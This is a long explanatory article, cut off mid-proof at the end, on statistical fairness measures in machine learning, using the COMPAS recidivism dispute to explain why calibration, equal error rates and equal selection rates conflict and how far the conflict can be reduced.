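# Fairness in machine learning: conflicting measures, context and the aim of reducing harm

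## What fairness measures compare, and how the COMPAS dispute began

Fairness in machine learning is a field of research on systems that learn from past records to make or guide decisions about people, such as who gets a loan, who waits for trial in jail and who receives extra medical care. Researchers study how these systems treat different groups, when a difference in treatment is wrong, and what developers and officials can do about it. They draw on statistics, law and moral philosophy. Much of their work deals with the problem that there are several reasonable ways to measure fairness, and a system can be fair by one and unfair by another.

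The best-known case is COMPAS, a commercial tool that US courts have used to estimate whether a defendant will commit another crime. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica reported that COMPAS was biased against Black defendants. Northpointe, the company that makes it, analysed the same data and rejected the charge. Neither side had made a simple arithmetical mistake, and explaining how they still disagreed requires a few terms.

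### From past records to a decision

A developer trains a model on records of people whose outcomes are known. Each record holds facts about a person, such as income, age and prior arrests, and a label, which is the outcome the model learns to predict. For a bank, the label might be whether a past borrower repaid. A training algorithm searches for a rule that predicts the labels from the facts as accurately as possible, and the developer then applies the rule to people whose outcomes aren't yet known.

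The label may differ from what the system's users care about. Courts, for example, care about crime, but their records show arrests. A person who reoffends without being caught is recorded as not having reoffended, and heavier policing of one neighbourhood produces more arrests there even if its residents commit crimes at the same rate as people elsewhere.

The model usually produces a risk score, an estimate from 0 to 1 of the probability that a person has the outcome. The textbook chapter *Classification* describes the ideal score as a kind of lookup table that gives, for each combination of recorded facts, the share of people with those facts who have the outcome. Real models only approximate this, because no dataset has enough people for every combination. A score of 0.3 is therefore an estimate that about 30% of people with similar records have the outcome, not a measurement of something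 inside the individual.

To turn scores into decisions, someone picks a threshold, the risk score above which the system flags, selects or treats a person. If a wrongful flag and a missed case are equally harmful, a threshold of 0.5 gives the least total harm. If a wrongful flag is nine times as harmful as a miss, the best threshold is 0.9, because at that score a 10% chance of a wrongful flag balances a 90% chance of a miss. Raising the threshold leads to fewer wrongful flags but more misses, and how to weigh one against the other is a question of values.

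Deleting race or sex from the records does little to stop it from affecting the scores. Many other facts correlate slightly with group membership, and *Classification* explains that a model can combine them into a good stand-in for the deleted attribute. COMPAS, for example, does not use race as an input. The philosopher Brian Hedden notes in *On Statistical Criteria of Algorithmic Fairness* that its questionnaire instead covers prior arrests, criminal behaviour among friends and family, employment, housing, substance use and personality.

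### Reading the rates off a table

The counts below come from ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm*, the technical companion to the 2016 story. COMPAS scores run from 1 to 10 instead of 0 to 1, and Northpointe labels 1 to 4 "low", 5 to 7 "medium" and 8 to 10 "high". ProPublica set the threshold between 4 and 5, so a medium or high score counts as a flag. The outcome is a new arrest within two years.

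| | Scored low | Flagged (medium or high) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black, no new arrest | 990 | 805 | 1,795 |
| Black, new arrest | 532 | 1,369 | 1,901 |
| White, no new arrest | 1,139 | 349 | 1,488 |
| White, new arrest | 461 | 505 | 966 |

Take the 2,454 white defendants first:

- The **base rate** is the share of a group that has the outcome: 966 of 2,454, or 39%.
- The **selection rate** is the share that the system flags: 854 of 2,454, or 35%.
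- The **false positive rate** is the share wrongly flagged among people without the outcome: 349 of 1,488, or 23%.
- The **false negative rate** is the share missed among people with the outcome: 461 of 966, or 48%.
- The **positive predictive value** is the share of flagged people who have the outcome: 505 of 854, or 59%.

Most of the confusion in this subject comes from the denominators. The same 349 wrongly flagged white defendants make up 23% of white defendants with no new arrest and 41% of white defendants who were flagged. The first percentage is relevant to a defendant who will not be arrested again, and the second to a judge deciding how to treat a flagged defendant.

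A disparity is a measured difference between groups in any of these quantities, whether or not it is unfair. For example, the base rate for Black defendants in the table is 51%, a disparity of 12 percentage points.

### Three families of measures

A fairness measure requires one such quantity to be the same in every group. Researchers have proposed dozens of measures, and Hedden examines eleven, but *Classification* sorts the measures into three families. In the formulas for these families, $R$ is the score, $A$ is the group and $Y$ is the outcome.

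**Equal selection rates** (also called independence or demographic parity) means that the system flags or selects the same share of every group. For scores, $R$ must be statistically independent of $A$. The moral argument is that groups have an equal claim to what an institution hands out, so benefits and burdens should fall on them in proportion to their size. *Relative notions of fairness*, a later chapter of the same textbook, offers a more careful version in which individuals differ in ability and ambition, but those differences should cancel out across whole groups.

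Critics usually object that this measure ignores base rates. Hedden points out that even a perfect predictor would violate it whenever base rates differ between groups. An institution can also satisfy the measure while making careless decisions. *Classification* describes a company that hires from two groups at the same rate, but chooses carefully from one and carelessly from the other. The carelessly chosen hires do worse on the job, so their group acquires a poor track record because of how the company hired.

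**Equal error rates** (separation, or equalized odds) means that the false positive and false negative rates are the same in every group. Formally, $R$ is independent of $A$ among people with the same $Y$. The rationale is that people who behave alike should face the same risk of a mistake, whichever group they belong to. Some researchers require only equal false negative rates when a positive prediction means a job or a loan, a measure called "equality of opportunity". A version for raw scores, called balance, requires the average score to be the same in every group among people who have the outcome, and likewise among people who do not.

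*Relative notions of fairness* calls this family of measures the hardest to connect rigorously to a moral principle, but grants that it captures a widely held intuition. Part of the difficulty is that the two errors are not equally serious. Jailing someone who would not have reoffended wrongs that person directly, while releasing someone who does reoffend harms public safety. The harm to public safety depends mostly on how many such people are released and much less on which group they belong to.

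**Calibration within groups** means that in every group, of the people who receive a score of $s$, a share $s$ have the outcome:

$$P(Y=1 \mid R=s, A=a) = s \quad \text{for every score } s \text{ and group } a.$$

The moral idea behind calibration is that a score should be the same evidence about a person whatever their group. Sufficiency, a slightly weaker condition, requires only that at each score $s$ the same share of people in every group have the predicted outcome, even if that share does not equal $s$. When a threshold turns scores into flags, the closest equivalent is predictive parity, which requires equal positive predictive value across groups.

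Ordinary training tends to produce calibrated scores without anyone aiming for them, provided the model can infer group membership from the data. Calibration is therefore a convenient standard, but a rather low one. A bank could give every applicant from one group that group's average risk, assess everyone else in detail, and still have perfectly calibrated scores. Creditworthy members of the first group could reasonably object that their scores overstated their risk.

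All three measures have two limitations. A system can have equal selection or error rates at one threshold and unequal ones at another, and Smola and Smola (2026) prove in *The Pokémon Theorem* that, for a score with infinitely many possible values, checking a finite number of thresholds cannot show that the rates are equal at all of them. The measures also cover only the people who reach the system. If a bank discouraged a random half of one group from applying, none of the three measures would change, as *Relative notions of fairness* observes.

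Individual fairness, a separate tradition, compares people instead of groups. It requires that people who are similar in ways relevant to a decision get similar decisions, so what it requires in practice depends largely on who defines "similar".

### What "bias" means, and two kinds of harm

People use the word "bias" for at least three things. In statistics, it means systematic error. T. Anne Cleary, who worked on educational tests in the 1960s, called a test biased against a group if its predictions for that group were consistently too high or too low. Hutchinson and Mitchell (2018), in *50 Years of Test (Un)fairness*, credit Cleary with the first quantitative measure of test bias. In much journalism and computer science, "bias" means any disparity. In moral and legal argument, it means a wrong done to a group, which *Relative notions of fairness* describes as treatment that systematically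 disadvantages one social group relative to others. Philosophers disagree about what makes such treatment wrong. Some point to the use of irrelevant traits, some to the demeaning message it sends, and others to the way it adds new disadvantage to past injustice.

One of these senses can easily apply without the others. A perfect forecast of loan repayment has no systematic error, but it produces a disparity in approvals if one group repays less often. Whether the lender wrongs that group depends on why its members repay less often and what lenders owe people in their position, neither of which can be learned from the forecast.

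Harms divide in a similar way, into harms of allocation and harms of representation. Yan, Piech and colleagues (2021), in a Stanford course, say harms of allocation occur when AI systems "unequally extend or withhold opportunities, resources, or information". Kilbertus (2021), in *Beyond traditional assumptions in fair machine learning*, gives the example of Amazon's free same-day delivery, which at its launch left out predominantly Black ZIP codes in some cities. Harms of representation occur when a system depicts a group in a stereotyped or demeaning way, or leaves it out. Kilbertus's examples include Google Translate, which in 2018 attached stereotypical genders to certain occupations, and image searches that underrepresented women in a range of jobs, though neither result directly deprived anyone of a loan or a job.

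The three families of measures suit harms of allocation much better than harms such as stereotyped translation. They compare decisions or scores across groups, and two of them also require a later outcome to check against, which a stereotyped translation doesn't have. Yan and colleagues add harms in quality of service, where a system works less well for some people, and note that these can become harms of allocation, as when a missed diagnosis leads to missed treatment.

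### The 2016 dispute

ProPublica obtained the COMPAS scores of all 18,610 people assessed in Broward County, Florida, in 2013 and 2014 through a public records request. Its reporters kept the 11,757 people assessed before trial and matched them to county criminal records by name and date of birth. In a random check of 400 cases, 3.75% of the matches were wrong. To compare error rates, the reporters used the 7,214 people with two years of follow-up. The counts in the table come from this group.

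Among defendants with no new arrest, COMPAS flagged 44.85% of Black defendants and 23.45% of white defendants. Among those who did have a new arrest, it rated 27.99% of Black defendants and 47.72% of white defendants as low risk. So it more often overestimated the risk of Black defendants and underestimated the risk of white defendants. When only "high" scores counted as flags, the false positive rates fell to 16% for Black defendants and 5% for white defendants, but the Black rate was still about three times the white rate.

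Northpointe's *Response to ProPublica* "unequivocally rejects" the finding of racial bias. The company based its case on predictive parity, the idea that a flag should be about equally reliable for either group. COMPAS largely met this standard in ProPublica's own counts, where 63% of flagged Black defendants and 59% of flagged white defendants were arrested again.

A second reply, *False Positives, False Negatives, and False Analyses* (2016), came from Flores, Bechtel and Lowenkamp, three criminal justice researchers who said they were not advocating for COMPAS. They took a slightly smaller set of 5,278 defendants from the same data and compared rearrest rates within each risk band. The rates were 29% for white and 35% for Black defendants in the low band, 53% and 56% in the medium band, and 73% and 75% in the high band. They also checked how well the scores ranked people. If one defendant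 with a new arrest and one without were picked at random, the rearrested defendant had the higher score about 69% of the time among white defendants and 70% among Black defendants.

This is evidence for calibration only in the weaker sense that the same score goes with roughly the same rearrest rate in both groups, because COMPAS's ten-point scores are not probabilities. The rates match less closely at the bottom of the scale than at the top. Where they differ, the scores understate the rearrest rate of Black defendants, the opposite of what the charge of bias would suggest.

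Flores and colleagues also argued that Northpointe had designed the recidivism scales for people under supervision after their cases were decided, not for defendants awaiting trial. That is a fair point, though it counts at least as much against Broward County's use of the tool as against ProPublica's study. Their objection that ProPublica had merged three risk bands into two seems weaker, because a judge who must release or detain someone has only two options anyway. When they recalculated the error rates on their own sample with the same cutoff, they still found the disparity that ProPublica had reported, with false positive rates of 42% for Black defendants and 22% for white defendants, and false negative rates of 28% and 50% respectively.

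The two sides agreed on most of the numbers but disagreed about which comparison should be used to judge bias. ProPublica compared error rates, while Northpointe and Flores and colleagues compared what a score or flag predicts. With base rates as far apart as 51% and 39%, an imperfect tool could not have been equal on both comparisons.

Every figure in the dispute counts arrests, so none can show whether arrests track offending equally well in both groups. Flores and colleagues write that racial differences in rearrest reflect the behaviour of both defendants and the justice system. That may clear COMPAS of statistical bias, but it doesn't settle how much of the gap is due to the police. In *ProPublica’s COMPAS Data Revisited*, Barenstein (2019) later reported an important problem in how ProPublica had built its two-year datasets, which many researchers have since used to test fairness measures.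 The table is therefore more reliable as an illustration of the measures than as a record of reoffending in Broward County.

Test designers had found the same conflict half a century earlier, after the US Civil Rights Act of 1964 led researchers to ask whether school and employment tests discriminated. In 1971, Darlington proved that two leading definitions of a fair test conflict unless the test predicts perfectly or the outcome is uncorrelated with group membership. Hutchinson and Mitchell find that by 1976 researchers had defined close equivalents of all three families of fairness measures.

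## Why the main fairness measures conflict

Within months of the COMPAS dispute, researchers proved modern versions of Darlington's result. The proofs use only school algebra, because all the measures are calculated from the same few counts, and fixing some of those counts determines the rest.

### How the base rate sets the false positive rate

*Fair prediction with disparate impact* (Chouldechova, 2017) links four quantities in one equation: the base rate $p$, the positive predictive value (PPV), the false positive rate (FPR) and the false negative rate (FNR). The equation follows from counting people in a group of size $N$.

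1. In this group $pN$ people have the outcome. The tool misses a share FNR of them and flags the rest, so it makes $pN(1-\mathrm{FNR})$ correct flags.
2. Correct flags are a share PPV of all flags, and wrong flags are the remaining $1-\mathrm{PPV}$. For each correct flag there are therefore $(1-\mathrm{PPV})/\mathrm{PPV}$ wrong ones. At a PPV of 70%, that means three wrong flags for every seven correct ones.
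3. Multiplying these two expressions gives the number of wrong flags. The false positive rate is this number divided by the $(1-p)N$ people who do not have the outcome.

The $N$ cancels, which leaves

$$\mathrm{FPR} = \frac{p}{1-p} \times \frac{1-\mathrm{PPV}}{\mathrm{PPV}} \times (1-\mathrm{FNR}).$$

Suppose a tool has a PPV of 70% and an FNR of 30% in each of two invented groups, whose base rates are 50% and 20%.

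| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| People | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| People with the outcome | 500 | 200 |
| Correct flags (70% of those with the outcome) | 350 | 140 |
| All flags (correct flags are 70% of these) | 500 | 200 |
| Wrong flags | 150 | 60 |
| People without the outcome | 500 | 800 |
| False positive rate | 30% | 7.5% |

The tool's flags are equally reliable in both groups, and it finds the same share of people with the outcome in each. But someone without the outcome is four times as likely to be wrongly flagged in Group A as in Group B. This difference comes entirely from the odds of the outcome, $p/(1-p)$, which are 1 in Group A and 1/4 in Group B.

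A designer can shift this inequality to another measure but cannot remove it. If the designer sets the false positive rate in Group A to 7.5% as well and keeps the PPV at 70%, Group A can have only 37.5 wrong flags and 87.5 correct ones on average, so the tool misses 82.5% of the people in Group A who have the outcome. If the designer instead lets the false positive rate in Group B rise to 30%, with the FNR still at 30%, Group B has 240 wrong flags and 140 correct ones, and its PPV falls to 37%.

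The equation allows two exceptions to the conflict, which Smola and Smola state exactly. A tool that never flags anyone wrongly has a false positive rate of zero in every group, and it can miss the same share of people in each. A tool that never flags anyone correctly also satisfies the equation, but nobody would want it.

COMPAS fits neither exception. As Chouldechova concludes, its error rates therefore had to differ at any threshold where its flags were equally reliable for Black and white defendants. The equation doesn't determine which error rate must differ, so the gap could have appeared as more missed cases among Black defendants instead of more wrongful flags.

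### The theorem for risk scores

Chouldechova's equation applies to flags at one threshold, while calibration is a property of the whole score, so a calibrated score can have different PPVs in different groups. For example, if the threshold is 0.5, and most flagged people score about 0.9 in one group and about 0.6 in another, the PPV will be about 90% in the first group and 60% in the second. So the equation alone doesn't show that calibration conflicts with equal treatment of people who behave alike.

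Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved that calibration within groups conflicts with balance, the version of equal error rates for raw scores. Balance requires two averages to each be the same in both groups: the average score among people who have the outcome, $y$, and the average score among people who do not, $x$.

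The proof begins with calibration. If 100 people in a group have a score of 0.3, calibration means that 30 of them have the outcome. Their scores also add up to 30. These two totals are equal at every other score too, so all the scores in the group add up to the number of people who have the outcome. Dividing both totals by the size of the group shows that its average score equals its base rate $p$.

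That average is also a mixture of $y$, for the share $p$ who have the outcome, and $x$, for everyone else:

$$p = py + (1-p)x, \qquad \text{or, rearranged,} \qquad x = \frac{p}{1-p}\,(1-y).$$

For Group A, with a base rate of 50%, this becomes $x = 1-y$. For Group B, with a base rate of 20%, it becomes $x = (1-y)/4$. If both groups share $x$ and $y$, then $1-y$ must equal a quarter of itself, which is possible only if $1-y = 0$. So $y = 1$ and $x = 0$. No score can be above 1 or below 0, so everyone with the outcome must have a score of exactly 1 and everyone without it a score of exactly 0. Only a perfect predictor meets all the conditions. On a graph, each group's equation is a straight line, and lines for different base rates meet only at the point of perfect prediction.

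The other exception is equal base rates, which make the two lines identical. A developer can then satisfy every condition by giving everyone the base rate as a score, but that score is useless for telling people apart. A more informative score may not exist, and Kleinberg and colleagues show that deciding whether one does is NP-complete if people with identical records must receive identical scores. No known method solves NP-complete problems quickly in every case.

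The conflict can remain even when calibration is relaxed. Smola and Smola point out that the proof requires only that each group's average score miss its base rate by the same amount. Subtracting one group's equation from the other's then removes the shared error and leaves $y - x = 1$, which again means perfect prediction. The theorem would therefore still apply to a tool that overstated the average risk of both groups by five percentage points.

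### Every pair of measures

Equal selection rates conflict with both of the other families. Take equal error rates first. A group's selection rate combines the correct flags and the wrong ones:

$$\text{selection rate} = p\,(1-\mathrm{FNR}) + (1-p)\,\mathrm{FPR}.$$

Suppose the FNR is 30% and the FPR is 20% in both groups. The tool flags 350 + 100 people in Group A (45%) and 140 + 160 people in Group B (30%). This 15-point gap equals the 30-point gap in base rates multiplied by the 50-point difference between the chance of a flag for people with the outcome (70%) and for people without it (20%). If the base rates stay the same and the error rates stay equal across groups, the developer can close the gap only by making those two chances equal, and a flag would then not help predict the outcome.

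This argument depends on the outcome having only two values. A lender might approve everyone who would repay in full, half of those who would repay in part and nobody who would repay nothing. If everyone in one group would repay in part, while half the other group would repay in full and half would repay nothing, the lender would approve half of each group and still treat people with the same outcome alike.

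In practice, the choice between equal selection rates and equal error rates often depends on the available data, because only error rates require a reliable record of outcomes. *Unravelling the (In)compatibility of Statistical-Parity and Equalized-Odds* (2026) links this difference to the adoption of equal selection rates in many legal and professional frameworks.

Calibration also conflicts with equal selection rates. Calibration makes each group's average score equal its base rate, and independence of score and group makes the averages equal to each other. If the base rates differ, a score cannot satisfy both conditions.

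Predictive parity alone does not create this conflict. A tool could flag 200 people in each group and be right about 140 of them, which gives equal selection rates and a PPV of 70% in both. Among the people it did not flag, 45% in Group A and 7.5% in Group B would have the outcome. The conflict returns if unflagged people must also have the same rate of the outcome in both groups.

Smola and Smola combine the three pairs in one theorem. The following results hold when the outcome has two values and the groups have different base rates.

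| Measures required together | What can satisfy both |
|---|---|
| Equal selection rates and equal error rates | Only a score that carries no information about the outcome |
| Equal selection rates and calibration within groups | Nothing |
| Equal error rates and calibration within groups | Only a perfect predictor |

### Calibrated scores with equal-error decisions

The conflict between calibration and equal error rates arises when a single output has to meet both requirements. Many systems have two outputs, a score and a decision based on it. *A Possibility in Algorithmic Fairness* (Reich and Vijaykumar, 2020) showed that the score can sometimes be calibrated while the decisions have equal error rates, even with the same threshold for everyone.

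The blog post *Calibration by group, error rate parity, sufficiency, and separation* gives an example in which a high-rate group has 40 people with the outcome and 10 without, and a low-rate group has 10 with it and 40 without. A tool flags everyone who has the outcome, plus 2 of the 10 people without it in the high-rate group and 8 of the 40 in the low-rate group. Both groups therefore have a false negative rate of zero and a false positive rate of 20%. Among flagged people, 40 of 42 have the outcome in the high-rate group (95%) and 10 of 18 in the low-rate group (56%). If the tool gives flagged people their group's share as a score and everyone else a score of zero, the scores are calibrated, and a threshold of 0.5 reproduces the original flags.

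This doesn't contradict Kleinberg and colleagues, because balance still fails. Among people who have the outcome, the average score is 0.95 in one group and 0.56 in the other. Predictive parity fails too, so a company could not defend this tool with Northpointe's main argument for COMPAS.

The method also has limits. With a threshold of 0.6, the tool in the example would no longer flag anyone in the low-rate group. Reich and Vijaykumar prove that the developer needs decisions that meet two conditions. Error rates must be equal across groups, and in every group the share of people with the outcome must be at or above the threshold among those flagged and below it among those not flagged. This is easier with more informative data and harder when one kind of error is far worse than the other, because the threshold is then close to 0 or 1. When Reich and Vijaykumar applied their method to COMPAS,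 it removed the gap in error rates and kept the scores calibrated. But such decisions are usually less accurate than the best ones the same data would allow, and a flag is still stronger evidence about members of one group than the other.

### Calibration leaves room for one error constraint

Pleiss, Raghavan and colleagues (2017), in *On Fairness and Calibration*, applied both requirements to the score itself and asked how far a calibrated score can satisfy balance. They treated $x$, the average score of people without the outcome, as a generalised false positive rate, and $1-y$, the average shortfall from 1 among people with it, as a generalised false negative rate. By the equation from the proof above, a calibrated score makes these two rates equal in Group A, while in Group B the generalised false negative rate is always four times the generalised false positive rate. A developer can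 make one of the rates equal across the groups, but the other will then differ by a factor of four.

Reaching even this partial equality has a price. Suppose the best calibrated scores anyone can build give a generalised false positive rate of 0.14 in Group A and 0.08 in Group B. Nobody can improve the scores in Group A, so the only way to make the rates equal is to make the scores in Group B worse. The method of Pleiss and colleagues is to pick members of Group B at random and replace their scores with the group's base rate, 0.2. The share of people to pick is

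$$\alpha = \frac{x_A - x_B}{p_B - x_B} = \frac{0.14 - 0.08}{0.20 - 0.08} = 0.5.$$

Half of Group B therefore receives a score that doesn't depend on their records. The scores remain calibrated, because 20% of a random sample from Group B will have the outcome. But the gap in generalised false negative rates grows, because the rate rises from 0.32 to 0.56 in Group B and stays at 0.14 in Group A.

Pleiss and colleagues raise two objections to their own method. It makes predictions worse for one group without improving them for the other, and it chooses at random whose information to ignore. Another method might spread the loss more evenly within the group, but they show that no calibrated method can reach the same equality with fewer errors. The first objection therefore applies to every way of combining calibration with an equal error rate when the scores cannot be improved for the group whose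 predictions were less accurate to begin with.

Sometimes a calibrated score cannot equalise even one error rate across groups. A calibrated score can do no worse than giving everyone the base rate, so the generalised false positive rate in Group B can never exceed that group's base rate of 0.2. If Group A's generalised false positive rate were 0.25, withholding information could not make the two equal. Pleiss and colleagues had this problem with the COMPAS data when they tried to match generalised false positive rates for Black and white defendants. Reich and Vijaykumar succeeded on COMPAS because they compared the shares of people flagged, not average scores.

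Two other datasets gave milder results. When predicting whether people earn more than $50,000, Pleiss and colleagues equalised generalised false negative rates for women and men, but this widened the gap in false positives. When predicting heart disease, they compared middle-aged and older adults using a weighted total that counted a missed case three times as heavily as a false alarm. The totals were already nearly equal, so the method changed little. For cases like COMPAS, they recommend collecting more data or finding more informative facts about the group with the worse predictions, which would reduce the gap without worsening anyone else's scores.

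### What the theorems assume

None of these proofs depends on prejudice, poor data or machine learning. Kleinberg and colleagues even assume that the decision-maker knows the exact probability of the outcome for every combination of recorded facts, which no real developer does. Their theorem applies equally to algorithms and to panels of doctors or judges. Their example is a test for carriers of a disease that is more common among women than men. Any imperfect test must have at least one of three flaws: its estimates are systematically too high or too low for one sex, the average estimate differs between male and female non-carriers, or it differs between male and female carriers.

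The proofs apply regardless of why the base rates differ. The measures conflict even if the gap in recorded rates comes entirely from heavier policing of one group. Better records might remove the conflict in that case, but they would not remove it where the underlying rates differ.

The theorems assume that base rates differ, prediction is imperfect and the measures must hold exactly. Kleinberg and colleagues also prove that nearly satisfying all the conditions requires nearly equal base rates or nearly perfect prediction, but this result does not specify how large the gaps have to be in a particular case.

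*Revisiting Fairness Impossibility with Endogenous Behavior* (Penn and Patty, 2026) drops the remaining assumption, that people's behaviour is fixed. In its model, each person chooses whether to comply with a rule, such as a tax law, and an imperfect system then decides whether to treat them favourably. Complying has a cost, which varies from person to person. A favourable decision is worth $r$, and complying raises the chance of getting one by $E$, so people comply when their cost is at most $r \times E$. The base rate of compliance therefore depends on the system and on how much a favourable decision is worth.

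This gives the institution another way to equalise base rates. Suppose compliance costs average 0 in one group and 1 in another, with the same spread, and complying raises the chance of a favourable decision by 50 percentage points in both. If the favourable decision is worth 2 units more to members of the high-cost group, their extra incentive to comply is 2 × 0.5 = 1, which offsets their higher average cost. The two groups then comply at the same rate, so the system can have both equal error rates and equal predictive values.

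The drawback is that the same decision has different consequences for different groups. Penn and Patty prove that this is unavoidable when one group's costs are higher across the whole distribution, which is how they represent structural disadvantage. If the cost distributions cross, equal consequences can work, but sometimes only by discouraging compliance in both groups. Some fines already rise with income, but setting consequences by race or sex would be much harder to defend. The approach also requires an outcome that people can change in response to incentives, which excludes medical diagnoses and past crimes.

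## The view that the conflict can be kept small

The theorems rule out exact equality, but few auditors require it and none could verify it. Suppose a tool's actual false positive rate is 30% in each of two groups, and an auditor checks 500 people without the outcome in each group. Chance alone will produce a measured gap of three points or more about 30% of the time, and of five points or more about 8% of the time. Anyone who uses such a tool already accepts small gaps, so what matters in practice is the size of the unavoidable ones. Bell, Bynum and colleagues (2022), in *The Possibility of Fairness*, argue that these are often small enough to accept, and that the theorem is "not a rigid barrier to equitable machine learning".

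### How much a small tolerance allows

Group A from the earlier example has a base rate of 50%, a PPV of 70%, and an FNR and FPR of 30%. The table shows what is possible for a second group at different base rates if its PPV, FNR and FPR may each differ from Group A's by up to five percentage points.

| Base rate of second group | FNR | FPR | PPV | Largest gap from Group A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 45% | 30% | 28% | 67% | 3 points |
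| 38% | 25% | 25% | 65% | 5 points |
| 20% | 25% | 25% | 43% | 27 points |

At a base rate of 45%, the tool meets the tolerance easily, and at 38% it uses the full tolerance on all three measures. At 20% it fails badly: even with both error rates moved five points in the direction that helps, only 43% of its flags are right. For a tool of this accuracy, a five-point tolerance therefore covers a difference of about 12 points in base rates, which is also the difference between Black and white defendants in ProPublica's counts.

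Bell and colleagues worked out which error rates a tolerance allows in general. Their simplest result replaces PPV with accuracy, the share of all decisions that are correct. If two groups have the same error rates but their base rates differ by $d$, their accuracy differs by $d$ times the difference between FPR and FNR, because a larger share of one group can receive a false negative rather than a false positive. A tolerance of $\gamma$ on each measure can absorb this difference in accuracy whenever FPR and FNR are within $2\gamma/d$ of each other. With a tolerance of five points and base rates 20 points apart, 75% of all possible pairs of error rates qualify. This figure is less impressive than it sounds because it includes tools no better than a coin toss.

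There is no such simple formula for PPV, so Bell and colleagues had a computer count the workable combinations of rates, rounded to whole percentage points. The count rose from 3,640 with no tolerance to 199,314 with a tolerance of ten points. With a tolerance of five points, there were still many combinations for base rates up to 20 points apart, and more when PPV was high. They say that base rates commonly differ by 10 to 15 points in practice. Their example is the US high school graduation rate, which is roughly 10 points lower for Black and Brown students than for white students.

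There was also more room to reconcile the measures when both base rates were near 50%. This follows from Chouldechova's equation, which depends on the odds of the outcome. Going from 40% to 50% multiplies the odds by 1.5, while going from 10% to 20% multiplies them by 2.25. A ten-point gap is therefore a much bigger obstacle when the outcome is rare, as it is in fraud detection and much medical screening.

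A version of the theorem still holds when the tolerance is tight, as Kleinberg and colleagues' result on near-equality implies. But their measure of performance lets a tool do very well while missing almost everyone with the outcome. In *Beyond Impossibility*, Gultchin, Giffard-Roisin and colleagues (2022) rule this out by proving that, unless base rates are nearly equal, a tool that meets a tight tolerance must be nearly always right. (A tool that is nearly always wrong also meets the tolerance, but its users could reverse its predictions.) Their theorem can't settle whether a tolerance of five points is achievable in a particular case either.

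### Tests on real records

Bell and colleagues then looked for workable selections in five datasets: exam results from Ukraine, student grades from Portugal, loan defaults in Taiwan, diabetes symptoms in Bangladesh, and US census survey data on income, employment, medical cover, moving house and commuting. Dividing people by sex, race, education or place of residence gave 32 cases. For each case, they checked whether they could pick a given share of the people, with 30% of the picks wrong, and keep all three measures in every group between 0.8 and 1.2 times their value in a reference group. They used ratios here because a tolerance of five percentage points would pass a tool with false positive rates of 0.2% and 4% for two groups, even though one rate is twenty times the other.

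In 15 of the 32 cases, a workable selection existed whatever share of people was selected. In another 14 it existed for some shares, and in three it existed for none. One of those three was the Ukrainian-language exam, where the base rates for girls and boys were only 6.4 points apart but, at 4.3% and 10.7%, one was two and a half times the other. For commuting time by race, the gap was 20.6 points but the base rates were closer to 50%, and a workable selection existed at any share from 5% to 55%.

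More accurate flags usually helped, as the theory predicts. When Bell and colleagues cut the wrong picks from 30% to 15%, the workable range widened in five cases, narrowed in two and stayed the same in the rest. Finer groups usually have larger differences in base rates, which narrows the range. For income, dividing people by race and sex instead of race alone cut the upper end of the range from 50% to 35%. For medical cover the range grew, which a stricter test wouldn't normally cause, so the individual ranges are probably approximate.

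The researchers also argue that the conflict is easier to keep small when places are scarce. Many programmes have a fixed number of places, and a calibrated tool's PPV rises if it selects only the people with the highest scores. Several of the exam cases worked only when the tool selected no more than 20% or 25% of students.

I think part of this benefit is an artefact of the test.

In the diabetes data, about 62% of people have the outcome. When there are places for only 5% of people, the tool finds roughly 6% of those with the outcome and misses 94%. When a tool misses nearly everyone with the outcome, the ratio between two groups' false negative rates is almost automatically close to 1. Rates of 99% and 90% would pass a test based on this ratio, even though people with the outcome would be ten times as likely to get a place in one group as in the other.

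A more basic objection is that Bell and colleagues picked people whose outcomes they already knew. That proves a fair selection exists, but a bank or school has to find it from the facts available beforehand, which may not be good enough. They accept this, and leave the search for models that can do this to later work.

Evidence from trained models is more mixed. Bell and colleagues build on *Empirical observation of negligible fairness-accuracy trade-offs in machine learning for public policy* (2021), in which Rodolfa, Lamba and Ghani reduced gaps in false negative rates on four public policy problems without lowering PPV. This is encouraging for meeting one fairness measure, but the study doesn't test whether a model can meet several at once.

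*Pushing the limits of fairness impossibility* (Hsu, Nandy and colleagues, 2022) tests a method for keeping the conflict small. The method sorts scores into bins and moves some people at random to nearby bins, with different odds for each group. It moves people as little as possible while bringing the gaps in selection, error rates and predictive value below chosen limits. In one comparison on new data, the largest error-rate gap in any bin fell from 3.3 to 1.4 points and the largest selection gap from 2.1 to 1.1, with almost no loss in how well the scores ranked people. But the largest gap in predictive value went from 14.7 to 15.5 points, a change well within the margin of error. In another comparison it fell only from 10.9 to 9.9. The method therefore made selection and error rates more equal but barely changed the gap in predictive value, the measure that conflicts with them. The small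 gaps are also for single bins, and they can add up across several bins when someone applies a threshold.

Gultchin and colleagues trained models to minimise whichever was larger, the gap in error rates or the gap in predictive values. On four datasets, including COMPAS, they often found a better balance than existing methods. This supports a modest version of the view, that developers who have aimed at only one measure can often do better on the others.

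Dai and Xiao (2025), in *Embracing Contradiction*, go further and recommend deliberately keeping conflicting measures, with an agreed tolerance for each. They argue that dropping a measure also drops the moral outlook of the people who care about it. They also say that training on conflicting goals can make models more robust, though a numerical example they give for this comes from image analysis.

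They also point out that how much accuracy is lost depends on the fairness measure. If two groups must have equal selection rates, their overall error rates add up to at least the difference in base rates. With base rates of 50% and 20%, a tool that selects 35% of each group must wrongly reject at least 15% of the first group and wrongly select at least 15% of the second, however good the model is.

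### An accounting identity for what remains

In *An Accounting Identity for Algorithmic Fairness*, Elzayn and Goldin (2026) ask how much unfairness must remain in a score, rather than whether the score can be fair on every measure. Their answer holds for any score $R$ that is calibrated for the population as a whole, even if it is miscalibrated within groups. Let $A$ be 1 for members of one group and 0 for members of the other, and let the outcome $Y$ be 1 or 0.

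The proof uses covariance, a measure of how much two quantities rise and fall together. The law of total covariance splits covariance into a part within classes of people and a part between the class averages.

1. Split the covariance of outcome and group by score. The part within scores is $C = E[\mathrm{Cov}(Y, A \mid R)]$, which is zero if people with the same score have the same outcome rate in both groups. Because the score is calibrated overall, the average outcome at each score equals the score, so the part between scores is simply $\mathrm{Cov}(R, A)$. Hence $\mathrm{Cov}(Y, A) = C + \mathrm{Cov}(R, A)$.
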